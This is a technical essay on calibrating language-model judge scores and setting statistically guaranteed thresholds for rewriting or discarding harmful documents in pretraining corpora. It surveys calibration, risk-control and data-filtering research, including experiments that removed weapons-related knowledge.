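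The method works well for the six-score judge because the judge's scores are nearly correct for a sample that is 20% harmful but otherwise like the corpus. In such a sample, about 1, 9, 30, 58, 84 and 96% of the documents at the six scores would be harmful. Starting from π_old = 20%, the procedure estimates a base rate of 2.3% (the true one is 2.4%), and every document gets the right action without any new labels. But a developer who just prompts a language model for a score doesn't know π_old, or whether the scores are right at any base rate. The method therefore makes most sense as a second step, after another method has corrected the scores on a labelled sample with a known share of harmful documents. Like Elkan's formula, it also assumes that only the base rate has changed.

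Many judges use only a few distinct scores, and for these the natural choice is to count the labels at each score. The correction is then a table with one row per score, and isotonic regression only adds pooling where the counts are out of order. The developer can label a few hundred documents at each score, including the rare high ones, instead of taking one random sample in which 70% of the documents scored 0. Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible fallback for scores with too few labels. Temperature scaling is the method least likely to help.

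Some rows need many more labels than others. To be 95% confident that documents scored 0 belong below the revise threshold, the developer needs about 360 labels with no harmful document among them. If the true rate is 0.1%, roughly 30% of samples that size will contain a harmful document, and the developer will have to label more. At score 10, distinguishing a true rate of 1% from the 0.83% threshold would take about 13,000 labels. Collecting that many isn't worthwhile, because keeping those documents instead of rewriting them would add only 0.005 to the mean cost.

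### Training the judge to state better probabilities

A developer who can fine-tune a judge can also train it to state better probabilities in the first place. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this for models that answer a question and then write down how confident they are, from 0 to 100%. At the point where the model writes the number, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 possibilities. Write w_i for the probability of writing i, and y for the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

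loss = Σ w_i (y − i/100)².

This is the squared error of each possible number, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. For a judge of documents, y would be 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a benign one.

The labels only need to record right or wrong, without a target confidence. If the true probability is η and the model writes the number i, the expected squared error is (i/100 − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on i, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the number closest to η.

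Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. Training took four minutes. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets. In the table, AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
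|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

These are averages over the five datasets. On HotpotQA alone, Llama's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but it also answered fewer questions correctly (33%, down from 36%). Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate the answers of GPT-4o, a model whose weights they could not change. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

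The rise in AUROC is the best reason to train the judge, because no order-preserving correction of the score can raise AUROC. The fall in ECE is less persuasive. The main comparison is with the untrained models, a method that averages several stated confidences, and two other training methods. It doesn't show how much of the fall a developer could get by fitting Platt scaling to the same 2,000 labels.

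Several 2026 papers use similar losses in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that get a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLCR, that also scores the model's stated confidence with the Brier score, so confident mistakes get a lower reward than hesitant ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

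*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports some of the largest gains. Training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's probabilities must partly separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Training a judge probably doesn't require reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

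All these experiments test whether a model's own answer is right, and the models were often wrong. Harm in a pretraining corpus is much rarer than those errors, and one difficulty this causes is that the judge's scale can be too coarse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Ministral to answer from 0 to 9, where 1 stands for 11%. Even a perfectly trained judge would answer 0 for every document with a probability of harm below 5.6%. In the six-score example, the pipeline would then keep the documents scored 10 and 30, and the mean cost would be 0.139 instead of 0.089.

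The Brier score also barely penalises errors at the bottom of the scale. A judge that states 0.9% when the true probability is 0.1% increases its expected Brier score by only 0.000064, so training does very little to correct it. An error that small can still move a score across the revise threshold, so a developer who trains a judge this way should check its lowest scores against labels.

### When the average error is small but the decisions are wrong

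The main objection to the first view is that a correction can look excellent on average but still be wrong where it matters. The next table shows three sets of probabilities applied to the same six-score corpus.

| | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 85 | 95 | ECE | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 12% | 35% | 70% | 0 | 0.089 |
| Raw scores | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 0.067 | 0.167 |
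| Near-perfect correction | 0.9% | 1% | 4% | 12% | 35% | 70% | 0.006 | 0.181 |
| Crude correction | 0% | 20% | 25% | 28% | 90% | 100% | 0.066 | 0.089 |

The near-perfect correction overstates the lowest probabilities by less than a percentage point, as described earlier. Its ECE is less than a tenth of the raw scores', but it leads to worse decisions than making no correction. The crude correction has about the same ECE as the raw scores but leads to the best possible decisions.

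Defenders of the first view accept this but reply that ECE is the wrong thing to measure. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who says 40% when the chance of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would make the same choices with the true probabilities. Hu and Wu propose measuring how much better the decisions would be if the probabilities were right. For the six-score judge and these costs, that improvement is 0.079 per document for the raw scores, 0.092 for the near-perfect correction and zero for the crude one.

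Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a formula for this loss when there are two actions, which one can apply to each threshold in turn. A document on the wrong side of a threshold adds a loss equal to the distance between its true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the denominator of the threshold formula. The denominator is 18.1 for the revise threshold and 2.9 for the filter threshold, so the same distance adds about six times as much loss at the revise threshold.

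Their hate-speech experiments suggest that this works in practice. They estimated the loss from labelled data with 15 bins and compared it with the improvement they got from isotonic regression. The two agreed closely (r² = 0.88), while ECE and three other measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the improvement. This is the most relevant evidence for the first view, since the task is close to filtering a corpus. But the experiments had only two actions, and few of their thresholds can have been as low as the 0.8% that matters here.

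A loss calculated for one set of costs covers only those costs, which seems to give up the advantage of not having to start again when they change. Hu and Wu therefore also define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), the largest loss over every possible decision problem whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

A low ECE therefore limits the loss from poor decisions, but only loosely when costs are lopsided. With H = 20, payoffs span a range of 20 instead of 1, so the limit on the loss becomes 40 times the ECE. For the near-perfect correction, this is about 0.22 per document, which is more than the cost of rewriting the whole corpus. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 would require an ECE below 0.00025. It is easier to calculate the loss for each set of costs the developer considers plausible, which takes no extra labels.

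Such losses are also hard to measure on a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never states the same probability twice. Because each probability appears only once in any sample, one could, with hindsight, replace every forecast with 0 or 1 to match its outcome and do much better. The measured loss therefore stays large no matter how big the sample is. The paper's remedy is to round the probabilities before acting on them, and to measure the loss of decisions made that way.

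In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) solve the same problem by measuring the error over ranges of probabilities and comparing only with corrections that preserve the order of the scores. They see little point in allowing other corrections, since nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. On their measure, isotonic regression has a guarantee for finite samples, whereas Platt scaling can stay wrong however many labels it gets, because the true relationship may not follow its curve. A judge with six scores mostly avoids this measurement problem, because many documents receive each score. Rounding to equally wide steps would also suit this pipeline badly, because rounding down to steps of 10 percentage points would make it keep every document with a probability below 10%.

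*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) corrects probabilities by taking into account the actions they lead to. It calls probabilities decision calibrated if the loss they predict matches the actual loss for every decision problem in a chosen set. For a pipeline, this means comparing the average stated probability with the true harmful share, separately for the documents it would keep, rewrite and discard. The paper's algorithm looks for the division into actions with the largest errors, shifts the probabilities in each group by that group's average error, and repeats.

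One such shift, using the thresholds already set, fixes much of the problem with the near-perfect correction. Without the shift, the pipeline would rewrite every document scored 60 or below. These documents have an average stated probability of 1.63% but a true rate of 1.05%. Lowering their probabilities by the difference, 0.58 percentage points, brings the documents scored 0 down to 0.32%, so the pipeline keeps them. It also wrongly keeps those scored 10, but the mean cost still falls from 0.181 to 0.093.

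Zhao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, with three actions and 500 randomly drawn sets of costs. The method made the predicted loss match the true loss much more closely, but improved the decisions only slightly. A pipeline may likewise benefit mostly in planning, since the developer would know in advance roughly how much harmful text will get through.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) also object in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that ECE overlooks the scores on which decisions depend. Their TH-Score uses only judgments with very high or very low confidence, usually within 10 points of either end of the scale, and is higher when a judge makes many of them accurately. The measure is simple, but its bands are the same whatever the costs. The lower band would treat documents at 0.1% and 9% alike, although the pipeline should keep the first and rewrite the second.

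Better recalibration eventually stops helping, because documents with the same score can have different chances of being harmful. Suppose half of the documents scored 10 come from encyclopedias, where 0.1% are harmful, and half from forums, where 1.9% are. The correct probability for that score is 1%, so the pipeline rewrites them all. If it left the encyclopedia pages unchanged, the mean cost would fall by another 0.01, or about 11%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that fine-tuning the classifier's last layer, or training a second model on its output together with the text, improved decisions more than any recalibration of the score. However, the second model could take ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. They also tested a separate correction for each kind of text, which took less computing time but improved decisions less. For a pretraining corpus, this could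 simply mean labelling a sample from each major source and keeping one table of true rates per source.

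## Second view: use the score only for ranking and choose thresholds on labelled data

The second view uses the judge's uncorrected scores only to rank documents from least to most likely to be harmful. It then uses labelled data to decide where in that ranking to set the thresholds.

The pipeline doesn't need exact probabilities, because its action depends only on which side of each threshold a document falls. Charoenphakdee and colleagues cite Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited data should not solve a more general problem as a step towards the one they care about. Estimating every document's probability is the more general problem, because the probabilities would determine the decision for any costs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that these estimates can be unreliable when a model has the wrong form for the data or is highly flexible, as neural networks are.

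Their method trains one classifier for each threshold. With the costs in the worked example (H = 20, B = 1, r = 0.05, d = 0.1, ρ = 0.1), training would weight a miss about 120 times as heavily as a false alarm for the revise threshold (0.83%) and 2.4 times as heavily for the filter threshold (29%). The pipeline would keep what the revise classifier passes, discard what the filter classifier flags and rewrite the rest. In their experiments, some training losses that cannot produce probabilities did better when labels were noisy, as labels for harm often are.

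### Searching for the cheapest pair

A developer who already has a judge can skip the training and search for the thresholds directly:

1. Label a random sample of the corpus.
2. For each pair of thresholds, add up what the pipeline's actions would cost on the sample. Each harmful document costs 20 if kept and 2.05 if rewritten. Each benign one costs 0.15 if rewritten and 1 if discarded.
3. Choose the pair with the lowest total.
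4. Label a second sample and calculate the cost of the chosen pair on it.

A developer who labels extra documents with rare high scores has to weight each label by the number of documents it represents.

The six-score judge has 28 threshold pairs to try, including those that never rewrite or never discard. The table gives the true mean cost of some of them.

| Rewrite from score | Discard from score | Mean cost per document |
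|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 95 | 0.092 |
| 30 | 85 | 0.093 |
| 10 | never | 0.104 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.109 |
| 0 | 85 | 0.181 |

The top three are within 0.005 of each other, so choosing the wrong one of them matters little. A random sample of 1,000 documents is too small to rank them reliably. About 150 of those documents would have a score of 10. In slightly more than half of such samples, at most one of the 150 is harmful, which makes keeping them look better than rewriting them, even though rewriting is actually better.

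The second sample is necessary because the lowest of 28 estimated costs is probably an underestimate. The search tends to pick threshold pairs whose estimates were low by chance on the first sample. Chance can shift these estimates considerably, since a single harmful document among those kept adds 0.02 to the estimated mean cost, more than a fifth of the true total.

### Both views choose from the same rules

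Searching for thresholds and correcting probabilities often lead to the same decisions. Suppose a correction g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always gets a higher probability. Then s ≥ a exactly when g(s) ≥ g(a), so a pipeline with thresholds a and b on the raw scores treats every document the same way as one with thresholds g(a) and g(b) on the corrected scores. Conversely, for any threshold on the corrected scores, some threshold on the raw scores splits the documents the same way, so both methods choose from the same 28 rules.

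Temperature scaling is always this kind of correction, and Platt scaling is one whenever its slope a is positive. Isotonic regression can give two scores the same probability, which removes some rules but adds none. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two scores, so it can produce rules outside the 28.

Isotonic regression is even closer to the direct search. Keeping a group of n documents, h of them harmful, instead of rewriting them changes the total cost by 18.1h − 0.15n, which is negative when the harmful share h/n is below 0.83%. At the cheapest cut, every run of scores just below it therefore has a harmful share of at most 0.83%, and every run just above it has a share of at least 0.83%, because otherwise moving the cut would save money. Isotonic regression pools neighbouring scores until its fitted rates satisfy the same conditions. The same argument works for the filter threshold,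 so a developer who fits isotonic regression to a sample and applies the cost-based thresholds gets the same pair of cuts as one who searches the sample directly, apart from ties.

The two views differ mainly in how they use labels and in what happens when costs change. Platt scaling fits one curve to all the labels, so documents scored 60 help to estimate the rate at a score of 10. The threshold search assumes no curve shape, and only the labels near a cut provide information about it.

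When costs change, a developer who chose thresholds by search has to repeat the search, but this takes seconds and can use the same labels, unless most of the labelled documents scored close to the old thresholds. Corrected probabilities have a larger advantage when costs differ between documents. For example, if long documents cost more to rewrite, the search needs a separate pair of thresholds for each range of lengths.

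### Limits in place of costs

The search above still needs the costs. Much of the literature on the reject option after Chow is meant to reduce that need, usually by replacing one cost with a limit.

One group of methods works on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Guan and colleagues describe an approach that picks two points on the curve to minimise total cost, and note that it is theoretically equivalent to Chow's rule with general costs. Write R₁ and F₁ for the recall and false positive rate at the revise threshold, and R₂ and F₂ for those at the filter threshold. For this pipeline,

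mean cost = π[H(1 − R₁) + (r + ρH)(R₁ − R₂)] + (1 − π)[(r + d)(F₁ − F₂) + BF₂].

The base rate π is separate from the curve, which helps when harm is rare. The developer can measure the curve on a sample with many harmful documents, estimate π from a random sample, and combine the two. This works only if the harmful documents in the first sample are typical of those in the corpus.

A second approach, bounded abstention, limits how many cases the classifier may reject and minimises the loss from errors within that limit. Pietraszek's version puts one limit on the overall share of rejected cases, which in a pipeline is the share of the corpus that may be rewritten. The best pair of thresholds for the six-score judge rewrites 27% of the corpus. If the developer can rewrite only 15%, the best choice is to start rewriting at a score of 30 instead of 10, which raises the mean loss only from 0.089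 to 0.093.

A limit on the overall share of rejected examples can still allow most of a rare class to be rejected. Guan and colleagues compared Pietraszek's method, which uses an overall limit, with their own, which limits the rejected share of each class separately. On an abalone dataset with 335 positive and 3,842 negative examples, Pietraszek's method with a 30% limit rejected 73% of the positives and had a recall of 26%. Their method rejected 28% of the positives and had a recall of 83%. However, these results for Pietraszek's method treated both errors as equally bad. When misses were counted as twice as bad, its recall rose to 73%. Separate limits can be set without stating how bad each error is, but the choice of limits still reflects a view about that.

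A third approach reverses the second by fixing the accuracy on the cases the classifier accepts and rejecting as few as possible. Charoenphakdee and colleagues place El-Yaniv and Wiener's work on selective classification in this category. A pipeline can do the equivalent by limiting the harmful share of the documents it keeps and flagging as few as it can. This is the most natural form of the second view when people disagree about H, because they might still agree on such a limit.

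Other methods learn the decision to reject. Cortes and colleagues train a classifier and a "rejector" together. Ni and colleagues found that, with more than two classes, thresholding a classifier's confidence could do better. In work on learning to defer, where rejected cases go to an expert, Mozannar and Sontag add rejection as an extra class the model can predict. A developer could likewise train a judge to answer "keep", "revise" or "discard". But the judge's training would then depend on the costs and on the rewriter's quality, so the developer would have to retrain it whenever either changed.

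### How to guarantee a limit

Suppose the developer wants at most 1% of the kept documents to be harmful. If they choose the highest revise threshold that meets this limit on a labelled sample, the full corpus may still exceed it, because the true harmful share may be higher than the share in the sample. Risk control adds a margin large enough to give a stated guarantee. This guarantee assumes that the labelled documents are a random sample of the corpus the pipeline will process.

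The simplest margin is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of n labelled documents in the kept group are harmful, the bound at 95% confidence is the highest true rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer harmful documents at least 5% of the time. When k is zero, a true rate R produces such a sample with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 299 kept documents are labelled and none is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is just under 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs 2,995 documents. If one labelled document is harmful, the 1% and 0.1% bounds need 473 and about 4,740 documents. If the pipeline keeps 700 million documents from a corpus of a billion, even the 0.1% bound allows up to 700,000 harmful ones.

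To check a limit on the share of harmful documents that the pipeline misses, the developer needs labelled harmful documents, because only those count towards the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the judge flags at least 90% of harmful documents, the developer needs 29 of them, and the judge must flag them all. Finding 29 means labelling about 1,200 randomly chosen documents at the six-score judge's base rate of 2.4%, or about 14,500 at a base rate of 0.2%.

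These counts apply to a threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one gives chance more opportunities to produce a false pass. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle this as a problem of testing many hypotheses:

1. List the candidate thresholds, or pairs of thresholds, before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, calculate a p-value: the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
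3. Apply a correction for the number of tests, and keep the candidates that pass.
4. Choose any of the survivors, for example the one with the lowest estimated cost.

The guarantee covers all the candidates that pass at once, so the last step can reuse the same labels. A developer can therefore set a limit on harm and minimise cost within it. The method also allows several limits, such as one on harm among kept documents and one on benign text among discarded ones, and a candidate must then pass the test for each.

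The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of candidates. With 28 pairs, the number of harmless documents needed for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 630. With all 5,151 pairs of whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100, it rises to about 1,150. The increase is modest for so many more candidates, but it is much larger when the true error rate is close to the limit.

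Fixed-sequence testing often avoids this drawback. The developer sets an order in advance, usually starting with the strictest threshold, then tests each candidate at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. For the six-score judge, the first test would cover keeping only the documents scored 0, the second would add those scored 10, and so on. This needs at most six tests, because the harmful share of the kept documents doesn't depend on the filter threshold.

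The procedure can still flag more documents than necessary. Keeping everything scored up to 30 would give a true harmful share of 0.58%, well within the 1% limit. But of 1,000 randomly sampled and labelled documents, about 930 would fall in that group, and the procedure would approve the threshold only if at most four of them were harmful. The expected number is 5.4, so approval would happen only a little over a third of the time. Otherwise, the procedure would flag at least 15% of the corpus, when 7% would have been enough.

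### A cheaper guarantee that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. Give each document a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the pipeline keeps it, and 0 otherwise. If the pipeline would keep k harmful documents out of n labelled ones, choose the highest revise threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

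The extra 1 on top counts the next, unlabelled document as a harmful one that the pipeline keeps. Since that document is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss cannot exceed the limit. If the pipeline keeps no harmful documents in the labelled sample, a limit of 1% needs 99 labels and a limit of 0.1% needs 999, about a third of the Clopper-Pearson numbers.

The saving comes from a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average loss over all the samples a developer might have drawn. With any particular sample, the loss may exceed the limit. In a test on images of gut polyps with a 10% limit on missed pixels, the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Probably close to half of the individual splits exceeded the limit. A developer who will filter a corpus once and then train an expensive model on it has good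 reason to prefer the stronger guarantee.

The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The loss above, which measures harmful documents kept as a share of the whole corpus, meets this requirement. But a stricter threshold can increase the harmful share of kept documents if the additional documents it flags are safer than average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a stricter threshold can increase the loss, the method can miss its limit by almost any amount.

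To fix this, they replace each document's loss with the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same change to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but omits the correction for sample size.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead considers how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled document is removed. For an error rate among accepted cases and a limit below 50%, the guarantee weakens by up to 2(1 − limit)K/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled documents and K is the expected value of the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking. With 1,000 labels and a 1% limit, a K of 5 raises the guaranteed rate from 1% to about 2%. K tends to be small when the score ranks well, because the error rate crosses the limit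 quickly. If the score ranks poorly, the error rate can stay near the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, so removing one document can move the threshold a long way.

### Judges that may decline to answer

Several groups have applied risk control to language models that judge other models' answers. None of them filtered a training corpus, but their results show how much the margin matters.

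*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. The paper sets the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with Clopper-Pearson bounds on 500 labelled pairs, aiming for 90% agreement with people at 90% confidence. The experiment was repeated on 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries.

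| Method | Runs that reached 90% agreement | Share of pairs judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on the sample | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Full system with guarantee | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The second row shows a direct search with no margin, which missed the target about half the time. The full system judged only two percentage points fewer pairs. This strongly supports adding a margin, although the rows also used different judging models.

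*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the same method on other data. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method reached a target of 85% agreement in 46.9% of runs with one set of judges and 37.0% with another. The paper's own method, which trains a small network to rank the judge's verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them, raised these figures to 51.6% and 42.8%.

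They blame the assumption that higher confidence means fewer errors, which often did not hold in their data. This is probably only part of the explanation, because fixed-sequence testing is valid in any order set in advance, so a poor ranking should make the system abstain more but not break the guarantee. Some failures may come from measuring agreement on a finite test set, where it can fall below 85% by chance even if the true rate is higher. Whatever the cause, a developer should check a guarantee on fresh labels before relying on it.

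*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search as a step between accepting a verdict and abstaining. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not. The method sets the thresholds by trying every pair on labelled data and picking the one that accepts the most verdicts while the Clopper-Pearson bound on their error rate stays within the limit.

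The middle action, web search, let the system accept far more verdicts. With Qwen3-8B as judge and a 20% limit on errors, it raised the share accepted from 7% to 82% on questions from the NQ-Open dataset. The gain came from the new evidence. On another dataset, HotpotQA, web search raised the share from 5% to 74%, but asking the judge to check its own verdict without any evidence raised it only to 7%. Sending uncertain documents to a second judge might bring a similar gain if that judge had information the first lacked, such as where the document came from.

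The main results are not corrected for the number of pairs tried, so the formal guarantee does not cover the pair the search selects. Even so, average error rates stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. When Badshah and colleagues applied Bonferroni's correction, the share of verdicts accepted fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They note that the correction is far too strict here because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. A coarse grid, fixed before looking at the labels, would reduce this drop in acceptance.

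MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, part of the documentation for an open-source library, gives the example closest in form to the revise and filter thresholds. It sets two thresholds on one score for whether an answer is made up, and the judge abstains when the score falls between them. Picking the best pair on the labelled sample gives 0.4 for both thresholds, so the judge never abstains. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are made up, is then 80.6% on the test set, against a target of 80%. Risk control raises the upper threshold to 0.5, which makes the judge abstain on 8% of answers and raises precision to 87.3%. The judge's scores are simulated and half the answers are made up, so the example shows how to use the method but is weak evidence of how it would perform on rare harm.

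### What a guarantee costs when the score ranks poorly

However many labels the developer has, a strict limit forces the pipeline to flag a minimum share of documents. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the formula for systems that may abstain, and it applies here if flagging a document counts as abstaining. Suppose the pipeline keeps a share q of the corpus, and at most a share α of the kept documents is harmful. The kept documents then contribute at most αq to the base rate π, and the flagged ones at most 1 − q, so π ≤ αq + (1 − q). Rearranging gives

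share flagged = 1 − q ≥ (π − α)/(1 − α).

Only a judge that ranks every harmful document above every benign one can reach this minimum. The next table compares that minimum with what the six-score judge needs, calculated from the true rates with no margin for sampling error.

| Limit on the harmful share of kept documents | Flagged with perfect ranking | Flagged with the six-score judge |
|---|---|---|
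| 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 30% |

At the strictest limit, the six-score judge flags 13 times as many documents as a perfect one, and nearly all the documents it flags are benign. A judge that could not rank at all would have to flag the whole corpus to meet any limit below the base rate of 2.4%. More labels would not help, because the columns are already calculated as if the developer knew the true rates. No sample could show that the limit in the last row is met, because the documents scored 0 have a true rate of exactly 0.1% and any margin would push the bound above the limit.

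In Kotte's experiments, the minimum abstention rate was often the main obstacle because the models made so many errors. On NQ-Open the average error rate was 80%, so a system limited to errors on 10% of the questions it answers would have to abstain on at least 78% of all questions. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%, the most powerful of three statistical bounds could certify only 80. For a pretraining corpus, the minimum is low because harmful text is rare, and imperfect ranking is the main obstacle.

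Some methods improve the ranking much more than others. Kotte combined several confidence scores into one, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.004 and certified nothing beyond what a single score had. Badshah and colleagues instead fine-tuned the judge to predict whether its own verdicts were right. With a 10% limit on errors, this raised the share of verdicts accepted on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%.

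## Third view: choose thresholds by training models on the filtered data

In the third view, the developer judges a threshold by its effect on a trained model, rather than on the documents as in the first two views. They filter the corpus at several thresholds, train a model on each version, and test each model for general ability and for the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. They then keep the threshold whose model has the best combination of results on these tests.

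One reason to choose thresholds by training models is that nobody can state H, the cost of keeping a harmful document, in advance. H depends on how much a model learns from one more document of that kind and on what people later do with what the model has learned. Setting a limit doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to justify allowing 1% of the kept documents to be harmful rather than 0.1%. Training a model at least measures how much it learns, and it accounts for redundancy between documents, which the cost formulas leave out. The judge doesn't need to be calibrated, since the threshold is only a setting to try.

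The developer still has to decide how much general ability to give up for a given drop in harmful knowledge. That trade is easier to debate than the value of a single web page, which hardly anyone has an intuition for.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and began by comparing six ways to score documents. One used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and another used a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of the harmful content. A third counted a document as harmful if a model specialised in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The method that needed the least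 compute counted names from a list.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. On these documents, the prompted judge had the highest F1 (0.96), followed by the fine-tuned one (0.94). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scored the corpus with the small fine-tuned model.

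Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered at a given threshold. Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, because the filtered set came from a larger pool, so differences between them can't be due to the amount of data. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's accuracy above chance. Tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant loss.

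The reduction of a third is only a rough estimate. If the reported margins of ±0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The same tests also served both to compare thresholds and to report the result, which tends to make the chosen threshold look better than it is. On mathematics, filtering hurt at some thresholds and helped at others, probably due more to noise than to filtering.

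Chen and colleagues' most useful finding is that the benefit disappeared when they added the prompted judge to the fine-tuned model as a second step. The resulting models did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used to compare the judges. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. If the second step only reviewed what the first had flagged, it could have restored harmful documents to the corpus. That alone would not make a model more knowledgeable than one trained on everything, so part of the increase is probably noise.

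This result supports the third view, because a developer who relied on F1 would have thought the prompted judge was better. Someone who holds the second view could fairly reply that it calls for labels on a random sample of the corpus, whereas these labels came from exam answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against synthetic test documents than against labelling.

### Deep Ignorance

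O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, adding extra scientific and instructional text in a late phase that covered the last 50 billion. They filtered the data either with a blocklist alone, which catches documents containing at least two blocked terms, or with the blocklist followed by the classifier.

They did little tuning of the classifier's 0.0105 threshold, to avoid overfitting. They also trained and released a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the documents in the late phase instead of 4.96%, but they left it out of their table of results for filter combinations. Comparing the two would give the most direct evidence of how much the threshold matters, and since the model is public, anyone could run the tests without paying for the training.

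The classifier can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and remove the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This makes long harmless documents more likely to be removed by mistake. If 1% of harmless chunks scored above the threshold and these errors were independent, the filter would wrongly remove 1% of harmless one-chunk documents, 5% of those with five chunks and 18% of those with twenty. The average document in the main phase has only about 1,200 tokens, so this mostly affects books and other long texts.

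Under this rule, a document's score can also be lower than the probability that it contains something harmful. If each of twenty chunks has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the document has an 18% chance of containing something harmful. The filter would still keep it, because no chunk scores above the 0.0105 threshold.

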